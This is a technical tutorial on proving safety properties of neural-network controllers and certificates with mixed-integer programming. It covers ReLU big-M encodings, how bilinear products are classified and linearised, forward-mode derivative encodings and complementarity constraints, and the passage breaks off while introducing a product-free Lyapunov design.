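# Verifying neural networks with mixed-integer programming when the safety condition contains products

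## Background: networks, safety certificates and mixed-integer programs

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a given set. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers. Control engineers now apply the same tools to networks that steer a machine or score how safe its current state is. One family of methods translates the network and the negation of the property into a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be integers) and passes it to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU network, whose units output $\max(0,p)$ on an input $p$, the translation is exact because each unit is piecewise linear and a 0/1 variable can record which piece applies.

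### Verification as a search for a counterexample

Write $\mathcal X$ for a bounded set of inputs, $N$ for the network and $\mathcal Y$ for the set of acceptable outputs. The property is that $N(x)\in\mathcal Y$ for every $x\in\mathcal X$. A verifier works on the opposite claim:

$$\text{find } x\quad\text{such that}\quad x\in\mathcal X,\quad y=N(x),\quad y\notin\mathcal Y.$$

If a solver finds such an $x$, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on $x$. If the solver shows that no such $x$ exists, the property holds. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify a learned safety function in this form and omit the objective, because any counterexample disproves the property. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers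 using Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead minimise a function over $\mathcal X$ and check that the minimum is at least zero. Minimising also gives the size of the worst violation, but a solver that only has to find or rule out a violation can often stop sooner.

Many safety properties are implications. Take "wherever the certificate is at most zero, the constraint holds". It fails exactly where the certificate is at most zero and the constraint is broken, so a counterexample has to satisfy two inequalities at once. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the general requirement for a linear formulation: the input set must be a union of polyhedra, and the property must consist of linear conditions joined by "and" and "or". (Solvers accept only non-strict inequalities, so in practice "broken" becomes "broken or exactly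 on the boundary", within a numerical tolerance.)

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it always decides, given enough time. Incomplete verifiers reason about an outer approximation of what the network can output, and sometimes have to answer "unknown". The mixed-integer formulation is complete in principle, but Tjeng and colleagues point out that any complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one under a time limit. Time limits matter here because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Everett (2021) warns in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that solve times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size.

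### The big-M encoding of a ReLU

Take one unit with input $p$ and output $y=\max(0,p)$. Suppose that $\underline p\le p\le\overline p$ on the whole input set, with $\underline p<0<\overline p$. Tjeng and colleagues introduce a binary variable $\delta$ and write

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge p,\qquad y\le\overline p\,\delta,\qquad y\le p-\underline p\,(1-\delta),\qquad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

To see that this is exact, try both values of $\delta$.

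- **$\delta=0$.** The constraint $y\le\overline p\,\delta$ becomes $y\le0$, which together with $y\ge0$ gives $y=0$. Then $y\ge p$ forces $p\le0$. The remaining constraint becomes $0\le p-\underline p$, which is true anyway.
- **$\delta=1$.** The last inequality becomes $y\le p$, which together with $y\ge p$ gives $y=p$. Then $y\ge0$ forces $p\ge0$, and $y\le\overline p$ is true anyway.

At $p=0$ both values are possible and both give $y=0$. So the constraints admit the graph of the ReLU and nothing else.

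The name "big-M" comes from the large constant $M$ that some formulations use in place of both bounds. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares the two versions and finds the single constant, $M=\max(-\underline p,\overline p)$, slightly looser. They differ only when the solver lets $\delta$ take fractional values during its search. For example, if $p$ ranges over $[-1,10]$, then at $p=0$, where the true output is 0, separate bounds allow $y$ up to $10/11$, while the single constant $M=10$ allows $y$ up to 5.

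Bounds can be loose, which only slows the solver, but they must be valid for the proof to hold. If $p$ can reach 5 and the engineer enters $\overline p=4$, the program excludes every input that drives the unit above 4, so it can miss counterexamples among those inputs. Schwan and colleagues note, in their proof that such a network is exactly representable, that valid finite bounds always exist when the input set is a closed and bounded polyhedron. This is why the method needs a bounded input set. Schwan and colleagues also prove that a composition of representable functions is representable, so an engineer can chain a policy network, a piecewise linear model of the dynamics and a certificate network inside one program.

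Only an unstable neuron, one whose input can take either sign on the input set, needs the binary variable $\delta$. If $\underline p\ge0$, then $y=p$, and if $\overline p\le0$, then $y=0$. The saving depends on the network and the input set. In the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs had on average about 121 that the bounds could not prove stable, and verifying an image took 3.5 seconds on average. A network with the same architecture but different training had about 546 and took 136 seconds. Those input sets were small neighbourhoods of single images. A safety function must be right across the whole state space, so a larger share of its units will usually be unstable, although the networks tend to be far smaller.

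With $k$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^k$ on/off patterns, and fixing a pattern leaves a linear program. Branch and bound is the standard way to avoid trying them all. The solver first lets every $\delta$ range over $[0,1]$ and solves this relaxed problem. If it has no solution, there is no counterexample. If it has a solution in which every $\delta$ is 0 or 1, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional $\delta$, creates subproblems with $\delta=0$ and $\delta=1$, and treats each in the same way. *A Structure Exploiting Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes the same method for a control problem with a quadratic objective, where the solver can also discard a subproblem whose bound is worse than the best solution so far. A pure feasibility search can discard a subproblem only when it is infeasible, and the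 proof is complete once no subproblems remain.

### Safety certificates and their conditions

The properties that matter in control concern a system that may run forever. Let the state follow $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, where $x_t\in\mathcal X$ and the control $u_t$ is in an admissible set $\mathcal U$. A policy $\pi$ sets $u=\pi(x)$. A state $x$ is forbidden if $h(x)>0$, where $h$ is the constraint function.

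One could compute every state the system might reach and compare the result with $h$. Everett covers this approach, called reachability analysis, at length, and names Lyapunov functions and control barrier functions as alternatives that do not need the reachable set. A safety certificate is a function of the state, and sometimes of the control, whose sign marks a set in which some control can keep the system. Its conditions concern a single step or a rate of change, and induction or a similar argument extends the guarantee to an infinite horizon.

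*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a set $S$ as a safe invariant set if every $x\in S$ satisfies $h(x)\le0$ and has some $u\in\mathcal U$ with $f(x,u)\in S$. The second condition is forward invariance.

From here on, a certificate value of at most zero means safe. Much of the barrier-function literature uses the opposite sign, with the safe set where the function is at least zero. Negating the function converts between the two conventions and reverses the inequalities. An engineer who copies a barrier function from such a paper without negating it, then encodes "at most zero" as the safety condition, will be checking the unsafe set instead of the safe one.

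**State-value function.** For a trajectory that starts at $x_0=x$, define

$$V(x)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t\ge0}h(x_t).$$

This is the worst constraint value along the trajectory under the best policy. It is at most zero exactly where some policy avoids violations forever, so the set $\{x: V(x)\le0\}$ is the largest safe invariant set. The exact function satisfies the recursion $V(x)=\max\{h(x),\min_u V(f(x,u))\}$. A trained network will not satisfy that equation exactly, and Yang and colleagues consider checking it almost impossible. For a network $V$ and a fixed policy $\pi$ they verify two weaker conditions:

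$$V(x)\le0\Rightarrow h(x)\le0,\qquad\qquad V(x)\le0\Rightarrow V(f(x,\pi(x)))\le0.$$

The condition on $h$ is constraint satisfaction, and the condition on the next state is forward invariance. If a network satisfies both, every state in the set it defines is safe, though this set may be smaller than the one defined by the true $V$.

As a one-dimensional example, let $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ on $[-3,3]$, with $h(x)=|x|-2$ and the certificate $V(x)=|x|-1$, which two ReLUs compute as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)-1$. Constraint satisfaction holds because $|x|\le1$ implies $|x|\le2$. Under the policy $u=-0.5x$, the next state is $0.7x$, so forward invariance also holds and a solver would find no counterexample. Under $u=0$, the next state is $1.2x$, and $x=0.9$ is a counterexample because $V(0.9)=-0.1$ but $V(1.08)=0.08$. The ReLUs are unstable on $[-3,3]$. If the search is restricted to $[0.5,3]$, they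 all become stable and each check is a linear program.

**Action-value function.** The function $Q(x,u)$ scores a state together with a control. The exact version is $Q(x,u)=\max\{h(x),V(f(x,u))\}$. Its attraction is practical: a safety filter can read off from $Q$ whether a proposed control is acceptable, whereas a filter based on $V$ needs a model of the dynamics to predict the next state. Li and colleagues require, for every pair with $Q(x,u)\le0$, that

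$$h(x)\le0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{some } u'\in\mathcal U \text{ satisfies } Q(f(x,u),u')\le0.$$

The words "some $u'$" make the search harder, because a counterexample is now a pair $(x,u)$ after which every $u'$ fails. One remedy is to let a trained policy choose $u'$. The condition holds if the policy's choice always passes, but any failure may come from the policy rather than $Q$.

**Lyapunov function.** Authors usually write $V$ for this as well; $L$ keeps the two apart. With the goal state at the origin, the conditions are

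$$L(0)=0,\qquad L(x)>0 \text{ and } L(f(x,\pi(x)))<L(x)\ \text{ for } x\ne0.$$

In continuous time the decrease condition is $dL/dt<0$. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, give the simplest example, the sum of squares $\sum_i x_i^2$, with the weaker condition $dL/dt\le0$. This stops $L$ from growing but does not by itself bring the state to the goal. A Lyapunov function is about stability, and its conditions do not involve $h$. It also gives safety if some set $\{L\le c\}$ lies inside the region where the decrease condition holds and $h\le0$, and then $L-c$ is a certificate with the usual sign.

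**Control barrier function.** Here the condition is on the rate of change under some admissible control. A function $B$ qualifies if $B(x)\le0$ implies $h(x)\le0$ and if, for every $x$ with $B(x)\le0$, some $u\in\mathcal U$ satisfies

$$\dot B(x,u)\le-\alpha(B(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is continuous and strictly increasing with $\alpha(0)=0$. Deep inside the safe set $B$ is negative, the right-hand side is positive, and $B$ may rise. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, and it may not. A common discrete-time version is $B(f(x,u))\le(1-\gamma)B(x)$ with $0<\gamma\le1$. In a paper with the opposite sign convention the continuous condition reads $\dot b\ge-\alpha(b)$.

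### Why samples and simulations cannot replace the proof

All of these guarantees require a condition to hold at every state in the set. Forward invariance means that if $x_k$ is in the set, then $x_{k+1}$ is too, so a trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it. If this fails at even one state $x^*$, the guarantee no longer applies to a trajectory once it reaches $x^*$. The trajectory may start at $x^*$ or reach it after a thousand safe steps, so a thousand-step simulation does not show that the next step is safe.

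Even dense sampling can miss a small region where the safety condition fails. Suppose the condition fails only in a cube whose side is one hundredth of the range in each of six state dimensions. The cube fills $10^{-12}$ of the state space, so the chance that any of a million uniform samples lands in it is about one in a million. Yang and colleagues report from practice that counterexamples become extremely sparse in high-dimensional spaces.

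Directed search does better than random sampling, but it can also miss counterexamples. Tjeng and colleagues compared their exact solver with a strong gradient-based attack on digit classifiers, where a counterexample is a slightly altered image that the network gets wrong. For one network, with the largest alterations they allowed, the attack succeeded on 39.2% of the test images. The exact solver determined whether a counterexample existed for every image, and found one for 49.0%. The attack missed about one in five of the vulnerable images. Safety functions differ from image classifiers, but a gradient search on either can stall in a region with no violation nearby.

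There is also reason to expect violations in learned certificates, because training minimises an average error over sampled states, which leaves some approximation error everywhere. Yang and colleagues identify another cause in the discount factor that the usual training equation includes to help it converge. The exact solution of the discounted equation marks too large a set as safe, so even a perfectly trained network would call some unsafe states safe. Sampling is still useful. They use gradient searches that need little computation to remove most counterexamples in batches before they call the exact solver, which returns only one counterexample per run.

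### Problem classes, and the trouble with products

Everything so far fits a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) as long as the network, the dynamics and the constraint function are piecewise linear. Quadratic terms change the problem's class and its difficulty. *An Alternating Primal Heuristic for Nonconvex MIQCQP with Dynamic Convexification* (Dai and Chen, 2026) uses "mixed-integer quadratic program" (MIQP) for a problem with a quadratic objective and only linear constraints, and "mixed-integer quadratically constrained program" (MIQCP) for one with at least one quadratic constraint. Either is convex if every quadratic part $x^\top Qx$ has a positive semidefinite matrix $Q$, meaning that $x^\top Qx$ is never negative. "Convex" here describes the relaxed problem, in which the integer variables can take fractional values. In the examples below, $\delta$ is binary and the other variables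 are continuous and range over $[-2,2]$.

| Class | One-line example |
|---|---|
| MILP | minimise $x-\delta$ subject to $x\ge2\delta$ |
| Convex MIQP | minimise $x^2-\delta$ subject to $x\ge2\delta$ |
| Nonconvex MIQP | minimise $ab-\delta$ subject to $a+b\ge2\delta$ |
| Convex MIQCP | minimise $x-\delta$ subject to $x^2\le1+\delta$ |
| Nonconvex MIQCP | minimise $w-\delta$ subject to $w=ab$ and $a+b\ge2\delta$ |

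The product $ab$ is nonconvex because, away from zero, it is positive where $a=b$ and negative where $a=-b$. Quadratic equations are nonconvex even when the quadratic term is convex. For example, the constraint $s\ge x^2$ describes a convex region, but $s=x^2$ also requires $s\le x^2$, which describes a nonconvex one. *Solving Sparse Mixed-Integer Quadratic Problems* (2025) gives the standard rewriting, which replaces each product $x_jx_k$ with a new variable $w_{jk}$ and adds the equation $w_{jk}=x_jx_k$. Every other expression is then linear, so these equations contain all the nonconvexity.

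In a convex problem, the solver can search the tree of binary choices much as it does for an MILP, with a tractable problem at each node. For nonconvex problems, Bonami (2024) notes in *Handling Nonlinearities with Gurobi 12* that the relaxation is NP-hard even with no integer variables. The solver must then also split the ranges of continuous variables, a method called spatial branch and bound. The commercial solver Gurobi accepts every class in the table, but its documentation still advises users to reformulate a nonconvex model as a convex one where they can.

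Such products arise easily in safety conditions. Li and colleagues build $Q(x,u)$ as the inner product of two network outputs, $Z_1(x)\cdot Z_2(x,u)$, because a fully connected network has difficulty capturing products of state and control. Each term of that inner product is bilinear because it multiplies two of the solver's unknowns. The sum-of-squares Lyapunov function has derivative $dL/dt=2\sum_i x_i\dot x_i$, so the condition multiplies the state by a network output if a network supplies the control and the control enters $\dot x_i$. For a barrier function under dynamics of the form $\dot x=f_0(x)+g(x)u$, the rate of change is $\nabla B(x)\cdot(f_0(x)+g(x)u)$, which multiplies the gradient of the certificate by the dynamics and by the control.

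The ReLU encoding cannot express these conditions exactly, however many binaries one adds. Once the binaries are fixed, the remaining linear constraints describe a polyhedron, so a program with finitely many binaries describes a finite union of polyhedra. The surface $w=ab$ over a rectangle in the $(a,b)$ plane is not such a union, because at least one piece would have to be a flat patch with some area, and the surface contains straight lines but no flat patch. Schwan and colleagues observe that MILP-representable functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set arbitrarily closely, so a piecewise linear approximation of $ab$ is always available. But a proof about the approximation carries over to the original condition only if the engineer also bounds the approximation error.

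## Finding the products in a safety condition and linearising those that allow it

Whether a product makes the problem nonconvex depends on its factors. A neuron's output times a fixed weight is linear. A few linear inequalities can exactly express a ReLU's on/off state times a velocity. A system state times a control input usually has no exact linear form. An engineer who sorts the products this way before choosing a solver can often keep the problem an MILP, and otherwise knows which terms require the extra computation.

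### Listing and classifying the products

The sorting takes four steps.

1. Write out the negated condition in the solver's own variables: the state, the control, each ReLU's output and each ReLU's binary. Expand anything that has its own formula, such as the next state, the policy or a gradient.
2. List every place where two variables multiply each other, including squares. Split longer products into pairs by giving the intermediate result a name.
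3. Mark each factor as constant (a number known before the solver starts), binary (restricted to 0 or 1) or continuous (everything else).
4. Treat each pair according to the table.

| Factors | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Constant × anything | weight × neuron output | already linear |
| Binary × bounded variable | on/off state × velocity | four linear inequalities, exact |
| Continuous × continuous | state × control | nonconvex, apart from special cases |

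A quantity is constant only if the solver does not choose it. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab et al., 2020) uses the function $L(x)=x^\top Px$ in two problems. The learner chooses the matrix $P$ while a finite list of sampled states stays fixed, so the change in $L$ over one step is linear in the unknowns. The verifier keeps $P$ fixed and chooses the state, which makes the same expression quadratic. Tuning parameters can also create products. The condition "$L$ falls by at least 10% per step" adds no product, because 10% is a constant. If the solver also chooses the decay rate, the rate multiplies $L(x)$ and the condition gains a product of two continuous unknowns.

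Some factors that look continuous are simpler. If bounds show that a ReLU is stable, its on/off state is a constant. The output of a thruster with levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be written as $u=\beta_1+2\beta_2$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are binary. Then $ux=\beta_1x+2\beta_2x$, and each term multiplies a binary variable by a continuous one.

A condition on a true product of continuous variables can also be linearised if it depends only on the product's sign. The inequality $ab\le0$ holds exactly when $a\le0\le b$ or $b\le0\le a$. Each case is a pair of linear inequalities, and one binary variable selects between them. This does not extend to sums, because $ab+cd\le0$ depends on the sizes of both products, so the encoding must represent their values.

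### Where the products come from

The table below lists common sources of products. The last column assumes that everything else in the condition is piecewise linear. An embedding is a vector that a network outputs. An embedded optimiser is a controller that computes each control by solving an optimisation problem.

| Source | Product | Factors | Problem class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-network that multiplies two embeddings | $Z_1(x)\cdot Z_2(x,u)$ | continuous × continuous | nonconvex MIQCP |
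| Quadratic Lyapunov function at a network-driven next state $x_+$ | $x_+^\top Px_+$ | continuous × continuous | nonconvex MIQP as an objective, nonconvex MIQCP as a constraint |
| Gradient of a ReLU certificate times the dynamics | $\nabla B(x)\cdot f(x)$ | binary × continuous, if written suitably | MILP |
| Control-affine dynamics with a network controller | $g(x)u(x)$ | depends on $g$ | MILP if $g$ is constant or piecewise constant, otherwise nonconvex MIQCP |
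| Dynamics that switch between linear modes | $\mu_i(A_ix+B_iu+c_i)$ | binary × continuous | MILP |
| Complementarity conditions of an embedded optimiser | $\lambda s=0$ | continuous × continuous, but fixed at zero | MILP |

For the quadratic Lyapunov function, Chen and colleagues maximise $x_+^\top Px_+-x^\top Px$ over a region around the goal, with a ReLU network as the controller. The matrix $P$ is positive definite, so the $x_+$ term is convex and the $x$ term, with its minus sign, is concave. The objective is therefore indefinite, and the problem is a nonconvex MIQP. They solve it with Gurobi 9.0, which rewrites the objective in bilinear form and applies spatial branch and bound.

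The difficulty can remain even when the closed-loop system is simple. Suppose $x_+=0.7x$ and $L(x)=x^2$. Substituting gives a change in $L$ of $0.49x^2-x^2=-0.51x^2$, which is concave and easy to maximise. But the solver works with $x_+^2-x^2$, where $x_+$ and $x$ are separate variables. While the binaries in the controller network are still fractional, no single linear map determines $x_+$ from $x$, so the relaxed problem stays nonconvex.

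Dynamics are control-affine if they have the form $\dot x=f_0(x)+g(x)u$. Whether the control term contains a product of variables depends on $g$. For a motor torque acting on a fixed inertia, $g$ is constant, so $gu$ is linear in the network's output. Samanipour and Poonawala, in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis using single-hidden-layer ReLU neural networks*, work with $\dot x=N(x)+Bu$, where $N$ is a ReLU network and $B$ is a constant matrix, so the control adds no product of its own. If $g$ takes one constant value in each of several regions, a binary variable can mark the region, and the product is then of a binary and a continuous variable. A coolant flow that multiplies a temperature difference gives a true product of continuous variables, because the temperature is part of the state and the network sets the flow.

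For switching dynamics, the binary $\mu_i$ is 1 in mode $i$ and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues avoid writing $\mu_ix$ as a product by giving each mode its own copy of the state and control, $x_i$ and $u_i$. If region $i$ is the polytope $F_ix\le h_i$, they require

$$F_ix_i\le\mu_ih_i,\qquad G u_i\le\mu_ih_u,\qquad \sum_i\mu_i=1,\qquad x=\sum_ix_i,\qquad u=\sum_iu_i,$$

and set $x_+=\sum_i(A_ix_i+B_iu_i+\mu_ic_i)$. In an inactive mode $\mu_i=0$, and since the region is bounded, $F_ix_i\le0$ forces $x_i=0$. In the active mode the copy equals the state. The inequality $Gu\le h_u$ is an artificial limit on the control that makes the same argument work for $u_i$. Chen and colleagues point out that this limit has to contain every control the network can output on the region, or the verifier will not search every state.

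### A binary times a bounded quantity

Let $\beta\in\{0,1\}$ and $l\le x\le u$. The aim is to force $p=\beta x$ with linear constraints. The four quantities $\beta$, $1-\beta$, $x-l$ and $u-x$ are never negative, so the product of one of the first two with one of the last two is never negative either. For example, $\beta(x-l)\ge0$ expands to $\beta x-l\beta\ge0$. Writing $p$ for $\beta x$ in all four products gives

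$$p\ge l\beta,\qquad p\le u\beta,\qquad p\le x-l(1-\beta),\qquad p\ge x-u(1-\beta).$$

These inequalities hold exactly when $p=\beta x$. If $\beta=0$, the first two, $p\ge l\beta$ and $p\le u\beta$, give $p=0$, and the last two reduce to $l\le x\le u$. If $\beta=1$, the last two give $p=x$, and the first two reduce to the bounds on $x$. When $x is also binary, $l=0$ and $u=1$, and the same constraints linearise the product of two binary variables.

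The argument holds only when $\beta$ is 0 or 1. If both factors are continuous, the same inequalities only bound the product, and they are then the McCormick relaxation, which the encoding of continuous products uses. They are just as loose for a binary $\beta$ while the solver treats it as fractional. For example, with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the constraints at $\beta=0.5$ and $x=0$ allow any $p$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, although the true product is 0. Fixing $\beta$ to 0 or 1 removes this gap, so the encoding is exact, but wide bounds on $x$ weaken the relaxations the solver uses before then. The bounds must also be valid, as in the big-M encoding of a ReLU.

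### A certificate with one hidden layer

An example is the certificate $V(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$, with the dynamics $dx/dt=-x$ on $[-1,1]$. Every trajectory decays to zero, so a correct verifier should find that $V$ never rises.

Let $y_1,y_2$ be the outputs of the two ReLUs and $\delta_1,\delta_2$ their binaries. The slope of $V$ is 1 when only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is on and $-1$ when only $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is on, which is $\delta_1-\delta_2$. By the chain rule,

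$$\frac{dV}{dt}=(\delta_1-\delta_2)(-x)=\delta_2x-\delta_1x.$$

Both terms are binary times continuous. With $p_i=\delta_ix$, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the four inequalities become

$$-\delta_i\le p_i\le\delta_i,\qquad x-(1-\delta_i)\le p_i\le x+(1-\delta_i),\qquad i=1,2.$$

The program also contains the big-M constraints for $y_1$ and $y_2$, and it maximises $p_2-p_1$. There are four on/off patterns to consider.

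| $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | States allowed | $dV/dt=p_2-p_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0\le x\le1$ | $-x$ |
| 0 | 1 | $-1\le x\le0$ | $x$ |
| 1 | 1 | $x=0$ | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | $x=0$ | 0 |

The maximum is 0, at $x=0$, so $V$ never rises. The big-M constraints are necessary even though the objective does not contain $y_1$ or $y_2$, because they tie each binary to the sign of $x$. Without them, the solver could set $\delta_1=0$ and $\delta_2=1$ at $x=1$ and report $dV/dt=1$, a false counterexample. At $x=0$, where $V$ has a kink, the binaries can take any values. This is harmless here because both products are zero, but kinks need more care in general.

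A maximum of zero does not prove that $V$ strictly decreases everywhere except at the goal. Chen and colleagues therefore remove a small box around the origin from the search. With $|x|\ge0.1$, the maximum in the example is $-0.1$. They then prove convergence inside the box from the eigenvalues of the linear dynamics that hold there. Another option is to require a definite rate of decrease, such as $dV/dt\le-\tfrac12V$. The objective becomes $p_2-p_1+\tfrac12(y_1+y_2)$, which equals $-\tfrac12|x|$ and again has a maximum of 0. That is now enough, because $-\tfrac12V$ is negative everywhere except at the goal.

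### Two ways to write the rate of change of a deeper certificate

With several hidden layers, the order of multiplication determines the problem class. Let the certificate have $K$ hidden layers,

$$z_0=x,\qquad z_i=D_i(W_iz_{i-1}+b_i),\qquad V(x)=\omega^\top z_K+\phi,$$

where $D_i$ is the diagonal matrix of the layer's binaries. For a fixed on/off pattern the network is an affine function, and Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, build its slope layer by layer in this way. The rate of change is the slope times the dynamics:

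$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\omega^\top D_KW_K\cdots D_2W_2D_1W_1f(x).$$

A chain of matrix multiplications gives the same number whichever multiplication is done first, but the solver needs a variable for each intermediate result, so the order determines which variables are multiplied together.

The obvious order is to compute the gradient first and then multiply it by $f(x)$. The recursion $g_{i-1}=W_i^\top D_ig_i$ starts from $g_K=\omega$ and ends at $g_0=\nabla V(x)$. Each step multiplies binaries by bounded quantities, so the four inequalities apply. The final sum, $\sum_jg_{0,j}f_j(x)$, contains one product of two continuous variables for each state dimension. The gradient takes only finitely many values, one for each linear piece of the network, but the solver represents it with continuous variables. The problem therefore remains nonconvex until enough binaries are fixed to make the gradient constant.

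The alternative is to start from the direction of motion and push it forward through the layers:

$$v_0=f(x),\qquad q_i=W_iv_{i-1},\qquad v_i=D_iq_i,\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=\omega^\top v_K.$$

Here $v_i$ is the rate at which the outputs of layer $i$ change as the state moves along $f(x)$. An active neuron's output changes at the same rate as its input, and an inactive neuron's output does not change. Each weight matrix is constant, so the only products are between a neuron's binary variable and the matching entry of $q_i$. Both orders apply the chain rule, and are known as reverse-mode and forward-mode differentiation.

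If $f$ is piecewise linear, the forward version is an MILP. It adds four inequalities for each unstable neuron of the certificate but no new binaries, because the rate of change uses the same on/off states as the certificate's value. If $f$ contains a bilinear term such as $g(x)u(x)$, that product remains in $v_0$, but the layers add no further products. Forming the gradient first would add one product for every state dimension. A discrete-time condition contains $V(f(x))$ instead of a gradient, so it needs a second copy of the certificate network at the next state, with its own binaries.

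For example, let $y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $V=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1+y_2-\tfrac12)$, so that $V(x)=\max(0,|x|-\tfrac12)$, and keep $dx/dt=-x$ on $[-1,1]$. The gradient is $\delta_3(\delta_1-\delta_2)$. If an engineer stores it in a variable $G$ between $-1$ and 1, the rate of change is $-Gx$, a product of two continuous variables. The forward version is

$$v_0=-x,\qquad v_1=\delta_1v_0,\qquad v_2=\delta_2(-v_0),\qquad \frac{dV}{dt}=v_3=\delta_3(v_1+v_2).$$

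At $x=0.8$, $v_0=v_1=v_3=-0.8$ and $v_2=0$, which is correct since $V=x-\tfrac12$ there. At $x=0.3$, the outer ReLU is off and $v_3=0$. If the engineer restricts the search to states with $V\ge0.1$, the maximum of $v_3$ is $-0.6$.

The example also shows that the forward version can give loose bounds. The inequalities for $v_3$ need bounds on $v_1+v_2$. Interval arithmetic puts $v_1$ and $v_2$ each in $[-1,1]$ and adds these ranges to get $[-2,2]$ for the sum, whose true range is $[-1,0]$. In a deeper network this looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

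Like this derivation, *Counter-example guided synthesis of neural network Lyapunov functions for piecewise linear systems* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2020) arrives at an MILP. It shows that, for Lyapunov networks with leaky ReLUs and piecewise linear dynamics, solving an MILP gives the largest violation of the Lyapunov conditions, and it demonstrates this on continuous-time and discrete-time systems. The continuous-time systems are the relevant comparison because only they involve a gradient. If the gradient and the dynamics had been multiplied as two continuous factors, the problem would not have been an MILP. The leaky ReLU needs only a small change to the forward version. It outputs $cp$ instead of 0 for a negative input $p$, where $0\le c<1$, so its slope is $c+(1-c)\delta$ and the forward step becomes $v=cq+(1-c)\delta q$, which still has one binary-times-continuous product.

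Forming the gradient first works when nothing that depends on $x$ multiplies it. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (2020) gives a mixed-integer program for the largest rate at which a network's output can change on a polyhedral input set. This rate depends on the size of the gradient, not on its product with any dynamics.

Another way to make the gradient constant is to list the on/off patterns before calling a solver. Samanipour and Poonawala do this for certificates and dynamics with one hidden layer. In each region $V(x)=p^\top x+q$ and $\dot x=Ax+a$ with known coefficients, so $p^\top(Ax+a)$ is linear in $x$ and one linear program checks the region. They report that this is faster than mixed-integer programming. For $m$ neurons in $n$ dimensions there are at most $\sum_{i=0}^n\binom mi$ regions. With 20 neurons, this bound is 211 in two dimensions and 60,460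 in six, compared with about a million on/off patterns. Their procedure handles hundreds of regions in seconds, but they say it needs improvement before it can handle the thousands that easily arise in higher dimensions. Ren and colleagues reduce the count further for barrier certificates by showing that it is enough to check the linear regions that meet the boundary of the safe set in a suitable way.

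### Complementarity conditions of an embedded optimiser

Some controllers compute each control by solving an optimisation problem. Model predictive control, for example, optimises a forecast of the system over a short horizon and applies the first control of the solution. An engineer may want to verify such a controller directly, or find the largest difference between its controls and those of a network trained to imitate it.

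A verifier cannot simply place one optimisation problem inside another. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) describes the usual remedy for linear dynamics with a quadratic cost, which is to replace the inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (optimality) conditions. Most of these are linear, except for complementarity, which requires the product of the slack $s$ (how far a constraint is from binding) and the multiplier $\lambda$ (the constraint's effect on the optimum) to be zero for each inequality constraint.

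Both factors are continuous, yet the condition has an exact linear form, because it fixes the product at zero and both factors are nonnegative. At least one of them must then be zero. One binary chooses which:

$$0\le\lambda\le M_\lambda\delta,\qquad 0\le s\le M_s(1-\delta),\qquad\delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

For example, a controller might receive a desired control $v$ between $-3$ and 3 and apply the closest value $u$ that does not exceed 1. It minimises $\tfrac12(u-v)^2$ subject to $u\le1$. The optimality conditions are $u-v+\lambda=0$, $s=1-u\ge0$, $\lambda\ge0$ and $\lambda s=0$. Valid bounds on $\lambda$ and $s$ are $M_\lambda=2$ and $M_s=4$. With $\delta=0$ the multiplier is zero, so $u=v$ and $v\le1$. With $\delta=1$ the slack is zero, so $u=1$ and $\lambda=v-1$, which requires $v\ge1$. Together the two cases give $u=\min(v,1)$.

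If the engineer had entered $M_\lambda=1$, the program would have had no solution for $v>2$ and would have missed any counterexample there. Bounds on slacks follow from the limits on states and controls, but multipliers have no such physical limits, so their bounds need a separate argument.

Sosnin and Tsay note that the encoded problem may be larger and take more computation to solve than the original quadratic program, but it turns evaluating the controller into a feasibility problem, which fits inside a larger mixed-integer program. Schwan and colleagues treat such controllers and ReLU networks in the same mixed-integer framework. The same technique applies to physical systems with contact, where either the gap between two bodies or the force between them is zero. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) lists linear complementarity systems, the general class with such conditions,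 among the systems that have a mixed-integer formulation.

### Designing a certificate without products

An engineer who trains the certificate can choose a form that never produces a continuous product. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, do this for discrete-time systems. The dynamics, the controller and part of the Lyapunov function are leaky ReLU networks. The full Lyapunov function is

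$$L(x)=N_L(x)-N_L(x^*)+|R(x-x^*)|_1,$$

where $x^*$ is the goal state, $R$ is a matrix with full column rank, and the 1-norm $|\cdot|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries.

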